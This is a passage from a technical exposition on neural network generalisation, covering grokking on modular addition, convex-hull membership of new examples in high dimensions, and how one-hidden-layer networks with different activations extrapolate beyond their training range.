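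Some results do not require exactly Gaussian inputs. Barzilai and Shamir's main lower bound holds for any inputs with light tails and nearly constant length. Bruna and Hsu report that gradient methods also work for spherically symmetric inputs, and for inputs very close to Gaussian if the information exponent is at most 2. They describe another approach that avoids the Gaussian assumption by estimating how the label changes around many different inputs, but it is hard to do efficiently in high dimensions.

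The guarantees also assume that new inputs come from the training distribution. As with the perceptron, a small error in the learned direction can cause large errors on inputs from a different distribution, even if the true rule stays the same.

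## When does a network stop memorising a table and learn the rule behind it?

Addition modulo p has few enough possible inputs that a network can be checked on every one, whereas a test on bell-curve inputs can only sample them. Each input is a pair of whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1, and the correct answer is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. When p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7, and the full table has p² = 12,769 entries. Researchers train a network on some of these pairs and test it on all the others.

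A network can fit the training pairs by storing each answer separately or by finding the rule, but only the rule helps it with the held-out pairs. The critical data fraction is the share of the table it must train on before it finds the rule.

### Adding with waves

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, uses a one-hidden-layer network with 2p input coordinates. The first p are zero except for a 1 in the position of a, and the last p are zero except for a 1 in the position of b. This coding hides the order of the numbers, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. Each hidden unit has one weight u(a) for every possible a and one weight v(b) for every possible b. It adds the two that apply and squares the sum. There is one output for each possible answer c, and the network predicts the c with the largest output. (For p = 2, the task is the labelling of a square's corners that no perceptron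 can produce.)

Gromov found weights that solve the task for any p. Give each hidden unit a whole number k, its frequency, and two random angles φ and ψ, and set

u(a) = cos(2πka/p + φ), v(b) = cos(2πkb/p + ψ)

Squaring u(a) + v(b) produces the term 2·u(a)·v(b), which equals the cosine of the sum of the two angles plus the cosine of their difference. The first of these depends on a and b only through a + b. If the unit's weight to output c is cos(2πkc/p + φ + ψ), multiplying the two gives

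½ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

plus other terms that still contain φ or ψ. With many units, the other terms have random signs and largely cancel. The terms without φ and ψ add up. For p = 113 and the frequencies 1 to 56, the cosines sum to 56 when c is the right answer and to −0.5 for every wrong one.

A single frequency would separate the answers poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 has a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer has a cosine of −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. Gromov reports that gradient descent finds weights close to this solution, but Mohamadi, Li and colleagues write in *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) that in their experience it did not seem to do so.

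### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that networks trained on such tables often fit all their training pairs early, get nearly all held-out pairs wrong for a long time, and then improve sharply. They called this grokking.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on 30% of the table for p = 113. A transformer turns each input symbol into a list of numbers and combines the lists with a mechanism called attention. In this model, a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units then processed the result. The model soon fitted the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other 70% approached 100% only after around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

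The trained transformer also adds with waves, using five frequencies. Removing everything else from its outputs lowered the loss by 70%, while removing those five made it perform worse than guessing. Nanda and colleagues then repeated both tests throughout training. Until epoch 1,400, the network only stored answers. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training loss stayed flat, but removing the five frequencies raised it by more and more, so the network was coming to rely on the rule. The stored answers still disturbed its outputs on held-out pairs. Weight decay removed them between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the test loss dropped.

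The same hidden progress occurs without a transformer. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with p = 31. Over a window of 7,500 updates, fixed in advance, held-out accuracy rose from zero to above 90% in every run, while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also fitted new output weights to the hidden units, using only the training pairs. These weights reached 90% held-out accuracy more than 3,000 updates before the network's own output weights did, so the hidden units had become useful well before the network's own accuracy reached that level.

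### Why fixed features need much of the table

Mohamadi and colleagues explain the delay as a late exit from the kernel regime, in which a network's features stay fixed. In their experiments, the features barely changed until the network had fitted its training pairs, then changed drastically. When they started training from smaller weights, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank and eventually vanished, though learning was slower.

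They also prove that fixed features cannot learn the table from a small part of it. The proof starts by renaming the numbers, using one scrambling for a, another for b and a third for the answers. Gradient descent takes the same steps on the scrambled table as on the original, except that the weights are in a different order. Every order is equally likely, because the starting weights are random and all drawn in the same way. The expected error on the addition table therefore equals the average error over all scrambled tables.

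A method with fixed features cannot do well on that average. Write each table as a list of p³ zeros and ones, one for every triple (a, b, c), with a 1 where c is the correct answer. After training on n pairs, the method's output is a weighted sum of np fixed functions, one for each training pair and each possible answer. The lists for the scrambled tables share a constant part, which makes up 1/p of their squared length. Otherwise they spread almost evenly over the p³ dimensions, so one fixed function captures on average at most about 1/p³ of a list's squared length, and np functions capture about n/p². As a share of the squared error of a network that always outputs zero, the expected error is thus at least

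1 − 1/p − (n/p²) · e^(2/(p−1))

For p = 113, a fixed-feature method trained on 21% of the table still has at least 78% of that error. Halving the error takes at least 48% of the table, or about 6,160 pairs. The cubic target with a thousand coordinates was hard for fixed-feature methods for the same reason.

The symmetry alone does not prevent a network from learning the rule. It holds throughout training, even after the features have changed, so a network that can grok addition can grok a scrambled addition table just as well. The bound also does not apply to a method that starts with the numbers already placed around a circle, because that method does not treat all numbers alike.

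A more serious limitation is that the bound concerns squared error. If a network outputs 0.1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, every prediction is correct, but its squared error is 81% as large as that of a network that outputs only zeros. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for the share of wrong answers, but they do not prove it.

### Why small weights need less

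Once the features can change, fewer pairs can be enough. Take a network with h hidden units, scaled so that its largest weight has size 1, and let its margin be the smallest lead of the right answer over the runner-up on any training pair. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithms, its error rate on new pairs is at most of order

√(p/n) · (h²/margin)^(1/3)

Periodic weights achieve a margin of order p with 8p hidden units. For networks of this width and margin, the cube root is of order p^(1/3), and the bound becomes √(p^(5/3)/n). The number of pairs needed then grows as p^(5/3), and the fraction of the table falls as 1/p^(1/3). Leaving out constants and logarithms gives these values:

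| p | Pairs in the table | p^(5/3) | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 2,809 | 750 | 27% |
| 113 | 12,769 | 2,640 | 21% |
| 401 | 160,801 | 21,800 | 14% |
| 1,009 | 1,018,081 | 101,500 | 10% |

With 8p hidden units, the network has 24p² weights, or 24 for every entry in the table. As in Bartlett's bound, the size of the weights matters more than their number.

The result describes how the number of training pairs needed grows with p, but it is a poor guide to the actual number. Even with a constant of 1 and no logarithmic factors, guaranteeing an error rate of 10% would take 100 · p^(5/3) pairs, which is more than the whole table unless p exceeds a million. The theorem does not rule out success with fewer pairs, and in practice far fewer were enough. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks and one-layer transformers on 2 · p^(5/3) pairs, which is 41% of the table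 for p = 113, and both kinds generalised.

### Varying the fraction

Nanda and colleagues varied the share of the table used to train their transformer with p = 113.

| Share of the table | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,277 | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 20% | 2,554 | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% | 3,831 | Delayed generalisation |
| 40% to 50% | 5,108 to 6,385 | Delayed generalisation, with a shorter delay |
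| 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Immediate generalisation |

The critical fraction for this set-up therefore lies between 20% and 30%. With p = 401, transformers trained on 5% or 10% of the table never generalised, while those trained on 20% or 30% generalised immediately. With p = 53, transformers trained on 30% of the table generalised only after Nanda and colleagues made the weight decay five times as strong.

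These results fit the p^(5/3) scaling, but they also fit any power of p from about 1.1 to 2, because the critical number of pairs is only known to lie between 2,554 and 3,831 at p = 113, and between 16,080 and 32,160 at p = 401. The close match between the percentages in the two tables is partly luck, since the theory does not determine the constant.

### What sets the critical fraction

One possible explanation is that the general solution is more efficient than the memorised one but slower to learn. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) attributes this suggestion to Vikrant Varma and colleagues. Nanda and colleagues make a similar argument, which they call speculative. Each additional training pair makes memorising more complex, while the complexity of the rule stays the same. Above some number of pairs the rule is simpler,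 and weight decay then favours it. If a network that has learned the rule is trained further on too few pairs, it should go back to memorising, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking.

This explains why a threshold exists and why a small table needs stronger weight decay, but predicting where the threshold lies requires measuring the weight penalty for the rule and for each stored pair. If neither penalty changed with p, the critical number of pairs would not depend on p. In the transformer experiments, that number grew at least fourfold from p = 113 to p = 401. Another difficulty is that Gromov's networks grok under plain gradient descent with no penalty on the weights, whereas Nanda's transformers needed weight decay or another form of regularisation. An implicit bias towards small weights might replace the penalty in Gromov's networks.

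Rubin and colleagues compare grokking to vapour turning into water. In their theory, noisy training with weight decay eventually makes each hidden unit's weights fluctuate around a favoured value. At first, the favoured values are unrelated to the target. At a critical point, values that match the target become equally favourable, and some units switch to them, like the first droplets forming in vapour. Beyond a second point, nearly all units have switched. For modular addition with p = 401, they calculate that the first units switch when the noise variance falls to about 0.227 and that the second point comes at about 0.175.

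The theory predicts an abrupt change in the features, and the weights after the change match Gromov's cosines. But the calculation for modular addition assumes training on the whole table and varies only the noise. It therefore has no held-out pairs and can't give the critical fraction of the table that the network must see before it generalises. Rubin and colleagues argue that less noise acts much like more data, which makes a threshold in the number of pairs plausible but doesn't give its value.

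Gromov treats the critical fraction as a measure of how complex a table is for a given training method. He finds that the fraction falls as p grows, and that it is smaller for AdamW, a variant of gradient descent with weight decay, than for plain gradient descent. He also expects that fewer training pairs would be enough if they were well chosen rather than random. Near the threshold, training takes so long that it is hard to tell whether a network will never generalise or just needs more time.

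Whether a network generalises depends on the rule as much as on the method. Gromov's networks learn a² + b² modulo p, for which he gives exact weights. For a² + ab + b², they reach full accuracy only when trained on more than 95% of the table, and for a³ + ab² + b, their accuracy on held-out pairs stays below 1% even when they are trained on 90%. Nearly all of the p^(p²) possible tables are random and have no rule to learn, so their known entries carry no information about the others.

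Gromov argues that grokking happens because, after a certain point, a network can reduce its training loss further only by learning the right features. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan showed that grokking does not require a falling training loss. In one-layer transformers with p = 89 and p = 113, the training loss rose while held-out accuracy approached 100%. Their method takes steps of fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep changing after the loss stops improving.

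Other recent experiments suggest that no single percentage applies to all set-ups. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) trained a transformer on addition and subtraction with 35%, 30%, 25% and 10% of the table. It found no grokking at 25% or below, and calls 25% the threshold below which generalisation becomes impossible. This threshold does not hold generally, because Nanda's transformers generalised from 20% with p = 401. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the table for p = 97 to produce grokking, because its networks generalised without the delay when trained on larger fractions.

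The training method can greatly change the length of the delay. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) modifies the update rule for a one-hidden-layer ReLU network and reaches high accuracy on modular addition after a few epochs, so a network can learn the rule without a long delay. A test at one fixed fraction cannot show whether such methods also lower the critical fraction.

### New pairs, familiar numbers

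A network that groks modular addition predicts the sums for new combinations of numbers it has already seen. This is not extrapolation in the sense of predicting outside the support of the training distribution, because the training pairs are a random sample of the whole table and any held-out pair could have been among them. Seeing every number is still not enough to find the rule. With 10% of the table for p = 113, each number appears about 11 times in each position, yet the transformer failed.

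The convex hull gives the opposite classification. A weighted average of training inputs can have a 1 in the positions of both a and b only if every input in the average is the pair (a, b). So each held-out pair lies outside the hull, even when it is the only one missing from the training set.

If 112 never appears as the first number in the training data, its coordinate is zero in every example. More such examples can't train its weights, u(112), just as they couldn't in linear regression. The weights stay random, or shrink to zero under weight decay.

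## Does a new example from the same source already lie outside the training data?

A held-out pair in the addition table lies outside the convex hull of the training pairs, although they all come from the same table. Balestriero and colleagues argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new example almost never falls inside the hull of a realistically sized training set. If extrapolation means predicting outside the hull, image classifiers extrapolate on nearly every new image, and many do it well.

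### Why new inputs miss the hull

An input lies outside the convex hull of the training inputs exactly when a perceptron can separate it from all of them. If each input has 100 independent standard normal coordinates, a new input has a length of about √100, or 10. We can draw a flat boundary at right angles to the new input, just short of its end point. A training input lies beyond this boundary only if its component in the new input's direction exceeds about 10. That component is a standard normal number, so the probability is about 8 × 10⁻²⁴. A trillion training inputs would almost certainly include none beyond the boundary, so the new input would be outside the hull. It would take about 10²³ training inputs before one was likely to lie beyond the boundary.

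The centre of the bell curve is much easier to enclose, but almost no inputs fall near it. The centre lies outside the hull only if a perceptron without a bias can give all the training inputs the same label. By Cover's count, the chance of this is one half for 200 inputs with 100 coordinates each.

The same happens with points spread evenly over a ball. In d dimensions, the part within 90% of the radius holds 0.9^d of the volume, which is 81% in the plane but only 0.003% in 100 dimensions. In high dimensions, nearly every new point therefore lies close to the surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* had already concluded that, for data of high intrinsic dimension, generalising requires going outside the hull even when training and new examples share one distribution.

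### How many examples would be enough

Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a theorem that Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi proved in 1988 for random points in a ball. As they quote it, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of n others approaches 1 as the dimension d grows if n is above 2^(d/2)/d, and approaches 0 if n is below it. For d = 100, the cut-off would be about eleven trillion examples.

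The original theorem instead concerns the probability that all n points are corners of their hull, meaning that none lies inside the hull of the others. For every fixed ε > 0, this probability goes to 1 as d grows if n = 2^(d/2) · d^(−ε), and to 0 if n = 2^(d/2) · d^(3/4+ε). With 100 dimensions, 2^(d/2) is about 10¹⁵. Somewhere above that number, a few points start to fall inside the hull of the others, but any particular point is still very unlikely to do so.

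A short argument by György Elekes shows that eleven trillion examples are far too few. Let the large ball have radius 1 and its centre at the origin. Each training point x defines a small ball whose diameter is the line from the origin to x. If a point z is outside all the small balls, then z·x < |z|² for every x. All the training points therefore lie on one side of the flat boundary through z at right angles to z, so z is outside their hull. This means the n small balls cover the hull. Each has radius at most ½, so in d dimensions the hull fills at most n/2^d of the large ball's volume. For eleven trillion points in 100 dimensions, this bound is about 10⁻¹⁷.

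Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, worked out where the change really occurs. If

n = (d/(2x))^(d/2)

for a fixed number x, the hull's expected share of the ball approaches e^(−x) as d grows. This share is also the probability that a new point lands inside. An even chance corresponds to x = 0.69, which for d = 100 gives about 10⁹³ examples. (The formula is a limit for large d, so the exponent may be a few units off.) The misquoted theorem thus makes the hull look far easier to fill than it is, and the claim of Balestriero and colleagues survives the correction.

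The number also depends on the shape of the source. Suppose each coordinate is randomly +1 or −1. According to an older result that Bonnet and colleagues cite, the hull starts to fill the cube at around 1.21^d examples, or a few hundred million for d = 100. But every new example is a corner of the cube, so it falls outside the hull unless it repeats an old one.

### Images and their features

Real images are not evenly spread over a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also counted how many test images lay inside the hull in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). When they kept only the centre of each image or shrank it, the share inside the hull fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixel values they kept. It was negligible well before the images reached full size.

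They then replaced the pixels with 512 features, picked 10, 20 or 30 of these at random, and counted again. The features came from a random linear projection or from ResNet18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, either untrained or trained on ImageNet.

| Data set | Training images | Random projection (10 / 20 / 30 features) | Untrained ResNet18 | Trained ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 83% / 12% / 0% | 94% / 21% / 0% | 95% / 52% / 14% |
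| CIFAR | 50,000 | 89% / 41% / 15% | 88% / 23% / 0% | 92% / 21% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 1,000,000 | 81% / 48% / 22% | 91% / 30% / 3% | 90% / 26% / 1% |

Leaving out features can move a new image into the hull but never out of it. If the image is a weighted average of training images in all 512 features, the same weights also work for any 30 of them. So if almost no new images are in the hull with 30 features, almost none are with all 512. But we can't conclude from a share of 90% with ten features that the share is also high with all 512.

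### Flat subspaces and curved surfaces

Balestriero and colleagues conclude from tests on artificial data that the number of examples needed before a new one lies inside the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. When a single number determined each input but the resulting curve bent through all d dimensions, the number of examples needed still grew exponentially with d. When normally distributed data lay in a flat subspace of dimension four, adding more coordinates around it made no difference. So even if images lie near a curved surface of low dimension, because they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, that alone would not reduce the number of examples needed.

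A circle shows why a curve's low dimension does not keep new points inside the hull. The circle is one-dimensional, but the smallest flat subspace that contains it is the plane. The hull of any number of points on the circle is a polygon that touches the circle only at those points, so a new point from the circle always falls outside the hull unless it repeats an old one. But with 100 evenly spaced examples, the gap between the polygon and the circle is at most 0.05% of the radius, and every new point is within 1.8 degrees of an example. If the label changes slowly around the circle, it is easy to predict.

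With fewer examples than coordinates, the hull has no volume. A new input then usually lies outside even the flat subspace that the examples span, which Ord calls hyperpolation. This happens whenever minimum-norm regression has more weights than examples.

### Changing the coordinates

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometric result but disputes the conclusion drawn from it. He trained classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then trained an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the outputs of those units into a short code and reconstructs them from it. The classifiers kept their accuracy on the reconstructed values when the code had eight numbers, and sometimes when it had only four. When the images were represented by these codes, nearly all test images lay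 inside the hull of the training images.

This does not contradict the counts for ResNet18, because the hull depends on the coordinates. A linear change of coordinates preserves weighted averages, but a curved one does not. If we describe each point on the circle by its angle instead of its two coordinates, nearly every new point falls between two old ones. The autoencoder makes a similar change of coordinates. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that both accounts are probably right, each in its own space. Membership of the hull therefore cannot by itself measure how hard a prediction is, since describing the same inputs differently can change whether a point lies inside.

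Bonnasse-Gahot also compared the hull with a simpler measure. In a code of 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside, so he could check which images the classifier got wrong. The distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than hull membership did, and the effect of membership was not consistent across networks and data sets. Even inside the hull, errors became more common as this distance grew. (For some ways of measuring distance, fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, did not follow the pattern.)

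### Outside, but not far outside

In *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), Yousefzadeh found, as Balestriero and colleagues did, that all test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 lay outside the hull. The CIFAR-10 test images also lay outside it when represented by the 64 features of a trained network's last hidden layer. In pixel space, their distance from the hull was between 1% and 27% of its diameter, and 10% on average. When he shuffled the pixel values at random, the test images lay much farther out. He therefore distinguishes moderate extrapolation, which stays within the scope of the training set, from leaving that scope, as when a network trained on photographs of shoes has to find tumours in liver scans.

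A later experiment in *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) moved each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest point of the hull. In pixel space, this lowered accuracy from above 90% to 33%, although it should have helped if extrapolation were the problem. The nearest point is a blend of training images, and only 27% of the images in these blends had the same label as the test image. Cameras don't produce such blends, so the moved images are inside the hull but outside the support.

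When he did the same with the features of the last hidden layer, accuracy did not change. There, 78% of the blended images had the right label, and about the same share of test images were closer to the hull than to the nearest boundary between classes.

### What predicts errors better

Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, found the same weakness in models that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. Their models are ridge regressions on fixed features, so they are networks with no hidden layer. When Zeni and colleagues kept only the two directions in which the features vary most, every test point was inside the hull. With the 10 to 20 directions the models needed to reach their best accuracy, almost none was. Whether a point was inside gave no information about the error, but errors in the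 predicted forces rose as the density of training examples around the point fell. The exact relation between density and error differed between materials and models.

For linear regression, a formula gives the uncertainty directly. Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, write the variance of the prediction for a new input x as proportional to

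xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x

where the rows of X are the training inputs, λ is the ridge penalty and I is the identity matrix. With 10,000 examples, 100 standard normal coordinates and a small λ, this is about 100/10,000 for a typical new input. Label noise then adds an error of about 1% of the noise variance. Ten times as many examples reduce this to 0.1%, although nearly all new inputs remain outside the hull. For an input ten times as long, the value is 100 times as large.

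The formula measures distance relative to how much the training inputs vary in each direction, so it also detects inputs that lie far out in a direction where the examples barely vary. But it assumes that the true rule is linear, so it can't detect whether the rule curves in a region without data.

Some evidence supports using the hull to define what lies outside the training data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* compares predictions inside and outside it on 109 data sets with between 2 and 3,758 features, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Logistic regression, another network with no hidden layer, scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside. The scores were 0.85 and 0.76 for support vector machines and 0.88 and 0.82 for random forests. Points outside the hull were therefore harder to classify on average, but they also tend to be farther from the training examples,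 and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

### Leaving the support

None of the guarantees for new examples from the same source requires them to fall inside the hull. In the teacher-student model with 1,000 coordinates, the best student reaches 99% accuracy after 44,000 examples, and almost all the inputs it gets right lie outside the hull. More examples improve these predictions long before there are enough for the hull to contain the inputs.

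Some engineering methods use the hull to decide which inputs a network may handle. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) traces the practice to Pierre Courrieu in 1994 and notes that it may be too conservative in high dimensions. When inputs have hundreds of coordinates, this rule would reject nearly every ordinary input, but it would accept the blended images on which Yousefzadeh's classifier failed.

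The guarantees no longer apply outside the support. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) examined tests that withhold whole groups of chemicals or structures from training. Most of the withheld materials lay in regions that the training data covered, and the models predicted them well. In the few tests with many materials outside those regions, performance did not follow the usual scaling laws, which predict steady gains from more data and larger models.

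*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines a measure of this risk. Among all models of a given type that are perfect on the support, it takes the worst performance at inputs up to a distance δ from the support. The measure is zero at δ = 0. For ReLU networks fitted to a curve between −3 and 3, it has no upper limit at any δ above zero, because one extra unit can change the output outside that range by any amount without affecting the fit.

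*Into the danger zone* (2026) obtains a limit by assuming that the true function is holomorphic, a strong form of smoothness under which its values in one region determine its values elsewhere. The error outside the training region then falls as a power of the number of examples, even after a large shift. How far outside the region this holds depends on how smooth the function is.

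## What does a one-hidden-layer network predict beyond the range of its data?

Outside the support of the training distribution, a network's output depends on its activation function, the particular weights that gradient descent reaches and the directions that the examples cover, because the examples alone do not determine it. For a network with one hidden layer, simple algebra explains most of this dependence.

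### Why ReLU networks continue in straight lines

Along any direction from the origin, the output of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with finitely many units eventually follows a straight line. At distance t in direction v, the input is tv, and a hidden unit with weights w and bias b receives t(w·v) + b. This sum changes sign at most once as t grows, so each unit switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, the slope of the output in t is the sum of a(w·v) over the units that are on, where a is a unit's output weight.

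The line can differ between directions. The six-unit network from the first section fits x² at the whole numbers from −3 to 3. To the right of 3, all six units are on and the output rises with a slope of 5. To the left of −3, all six are off and the output stays at 9. The network therefore outputs 24 at 6 and 9 at −6, although x² is 36 at both points.

This argument leaves open how far away the last switch is. Xu and colleagues prove a rate for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks trained on squared error in the kernel regime, where the hidden layer is infinitely wide and its features stay fixed. For every direction v there is a final slope β such that, for any step h > 0,

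|(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h − β| < ε once t is of order 1/ε

At distance t from the origin in direction v, the bias b of a unit with weights w can keep the unit from its final state only if |w·v| is smaller than |b|/t. With random weights, the share of such units falls in proportion to 1/t, so going ten times as far from the origin cuts the bound on the remaining change in slope to a tenth.

The constant in this rate depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem alone does not give the distance at which the output is nearly straight. In experiments, the output became nearly straight close to the data. Xu and colleagues trained networks in more than 2,000 settings, some with three hidden layers, and followed each along 5,000 random directions, from the edge of the training data to a distance of ten times its range. They fitted a straight line to the outputs in each direction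 and computed R², the share of the variation that the line explains. It was above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. The parabola x² would have an R² of only 0.96 between 1 and 11, so the outputs were clearly straighter than a parabola in most cases.

A ReLU network can therefore stay accurate far from its data only if the target is nearly straight along every ray from the origin. In tests with up to eight input coordinates and 20,000 training examples, networks trained on coordinates between −1 and 1 were tested on coordinates up to 10 in absolute value. They generally failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. The square root flattens as x grows, so its tangent line at x = 1 reaches 5.5 at x = 10, where the square root is 3.2. With suitable training settings, the networks correctly extrapolated the sum of the coordinates' absolute values, which is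 straight along every ray from the origin. They extrapolated linear targets under many settings.

### When the examples determine a linear rule

Without noise, linear regression on d input coordinates recovers a rule β·x exactly from any d linearly independent examples. A ReLU network needs more, because the slope of its output can differ between regions of input space. With one input coordinate and no biases, its output is one straight line to the right of zero and another to the left. An example at x = 1 determines only the slope on the right. In the kernel regime, a network trained on that example alone would output zero for every negative input.

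Xu and colleagues prove that, in the kernel regime, a network trained on 2d well-chosen examples of a linear function β·x, where d is the input dimension, matches that function for every input, however large. The training inputs are d vectors at right angles to one another and their negatives.

Their proof covers networks without biases, for which a short symmetry argument gives the same result. Each feature of such a network is the sum of a linear part and a part that is the same for x and −x, as in ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. Training in the kernel regime finds the exact fit f with the smallest norm. The function −f(−x) has the same norm and also fits, because the training set contains the negative of each input with the opposite label. Only one fit has the smallest norm, so f(−x) = −f(x). The parts that are the same for x and −x must therefore cancel, which leaves a linear function. The only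 linear function that fits d independent examples is β·x.

To check the result, Xu and colleagues computed the predictions of an infinitely wide network for 100 training sets of this kind. The test error was zero up to rounding.

With random examples, the trained network's output at any input also converges to β·x as n grows, provided that the examples can come from every direction. The precise condition is that the support of their distribution contains a connected set that includes a positive multiple of every nonzero vector. A cube of any size around the origin meets this condition. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to calculate how many examples a chosen error requires.

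The coverage condition also mattered for networks of finite width. Xu and colleagues trained them on 10,000 examples of linear rules whose inputs had up to 32 coordinates. The training coordinates went up to 5 or 10 in size and the test coordinates up to 50. The error was small when the training inputs covered all directions, but much larger when the first coordinate was always 0.1 or when some coordinates were only positive or only negative. Linear regression would have recovered the rule from the positive examples alone.

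Training data can cover every direction without including an example near each one. With 32 coordinates there are about 4.3 billion combinations of signs, and 10,000 examples can include only a tiny fraction of them. Predictions for the rest must rely on the implicit bias of training. Real data can easily fail to cover every direction, though. In an example from Xu and colleagues, camels appear only in desert photographs, so the data contain no camels against a green background, however many photographs there are.

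### The parabola with three activation functions

These guarantees are for linear rules. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured what one-hidden-layer networks predict for the curve x² when trained on inputs between −3 and 3.

The first test used a ReLU network of fixed width, which allowed it at most 12 corners, and increased the number of evenly spaced examples from 5 to 150. The error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The network used 10 corners with 5 examples and 12 with 150, so most of the improvement came from placing the corners better. No number of examples could bring the largest error below 0.027, because the best chain of 13 straight pieces misses the parabola by that much.

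Outside the range, the last piece continues roughly along the first section's tangent to the parabola at x = 3, the line 6x − 9. The gap between the parabola and this line is exactly (x − 3)², so it grows from 9 at x = 6 to 49 at x = 10 and 729 at x = 30.

A sigmoid network levels off instead, because each hidden unit's output approaches 0 or 1. In a network with 64 hidden units, the output approached about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the 9 at the edge of the data. The network's output is bounded, but its error grows without limit because x² does. Rocha and colleagues incorrectly describe the error as bounded. At x = 30 it is nearly 880, larger than the error of the line 6x − 9.

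The GELU, an activation function common in transformers, is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. Far from zero, a single GELU unit grows in a straight line on one side and goes to zero on the other. A network can grow on both sides, because it usually has some units that grow to the right and others that grow to the left. For example, GELU(x) + GELU(−x) approaches |x| far from zero.

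In the network that Rocha and colleagues trained on x², 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and 30 had negative ones. Far from the data, its slope was 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it output about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. They also trained 15 GELU networks of different widths, and 14 of them grew without limit on both sides. In the remaining network, all the input weights ended up positive, so the output approached a constant on the left. Between −6 and 6, the GELU network was closer to the parabola than the ReLU and sigmoid networks were, so a comparison over a short distance can mislead about behaviour farther out.

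The best activation function for extrapolation depends on the target. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, extrapolated a sum of tanh curves if the training range was wide enough. They did not extrapolate other targets. Networks whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions when they had one hidden layer but not when they had three.

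The network with three hidden layers fails even though it can represent the target, x². Squaring three times produces polynomials of degree up to 8, but suitable weights and biases can cancel the higher powers. The training inputs were between −1 and 1, where a leftover term of 0.0001·x⁸ changes the output by at most 0.0001. At x = 5, the edge of the test range, the same term adds 39 to the true value of 25.

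### Two conditions for a correct continuation

ReLU networks extrapolate much better on the target |x|, which equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), than on x². According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers |x| and continues it beyond the interval with almost no error. They conclude from this contrast that the network must be able to represent the correct rule, and that the training data must distinguish it from the other rules the network can represent.

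A large enough ReLU network can represent a sawtooth curve with 50 teeth exactly, which meets one requirement for extrapolation. But if the training inputs cover only three teeth, the data contain no information about the other 47. For piecewise linear rules, Rocha and colleagues therefore require every corner to lie inside the training range.

Strictly speaking, even that is not enough, because training never changes a hidden unit that is off for every training example, such as the unit q·ReLU(x − 4) in the first section. If that unit starts with large weights, it can ruin the network's predictions of |x| for x > 4, even though the network can represent |x| and the data include its only corner.

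A network can represent a nonlinear rule beyond the range of its data if the nonlinear part is supplied as an input. Xu and colleagues tested this with networks that predict how bodies move under gravity. Given only masses, positions and velocities, the networks extrapolated poorly to unseen masses and distances. They did better when the inputs also included each pair's mass and distance combined as in the law of gravity, which left only nearly linear steps to learn. The extra inputs contained no new information about the bodies, but choosing them required knowing the law.

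### Does only an exact representation extrapolate?

Rocha and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that a model can generalise outside its training distribution only if it computes an exact equivalent of the rule behind the data. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, makes a similar claim about models of physical systems. He argues that the model must have the same mathematical form as the true process, and that the data must determine its parameters. A unique best fit is not enough, since a straight line fitted to quadratic data also has one.

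Neither paper proves the claim. Rocha and colleagues say it is not a theorem, and Rowan writes that it is unclear how to prove his version definitively. He mainly argues that a model of the wrong form could be right in a region without training data only by extraordinary luck.

If generalising means making no error at any distance from the data, the claim is true almost by definition, because a network that is right everywhere computes the rule. Rowan's looser definition only requires the error to stay below a chosen tolerance in a chosen region outside the data. The parabola is a counterexample under that definition, because the line 6x − 9 has the wrong form but stays within 0.1 of x² up to x = 3.3.

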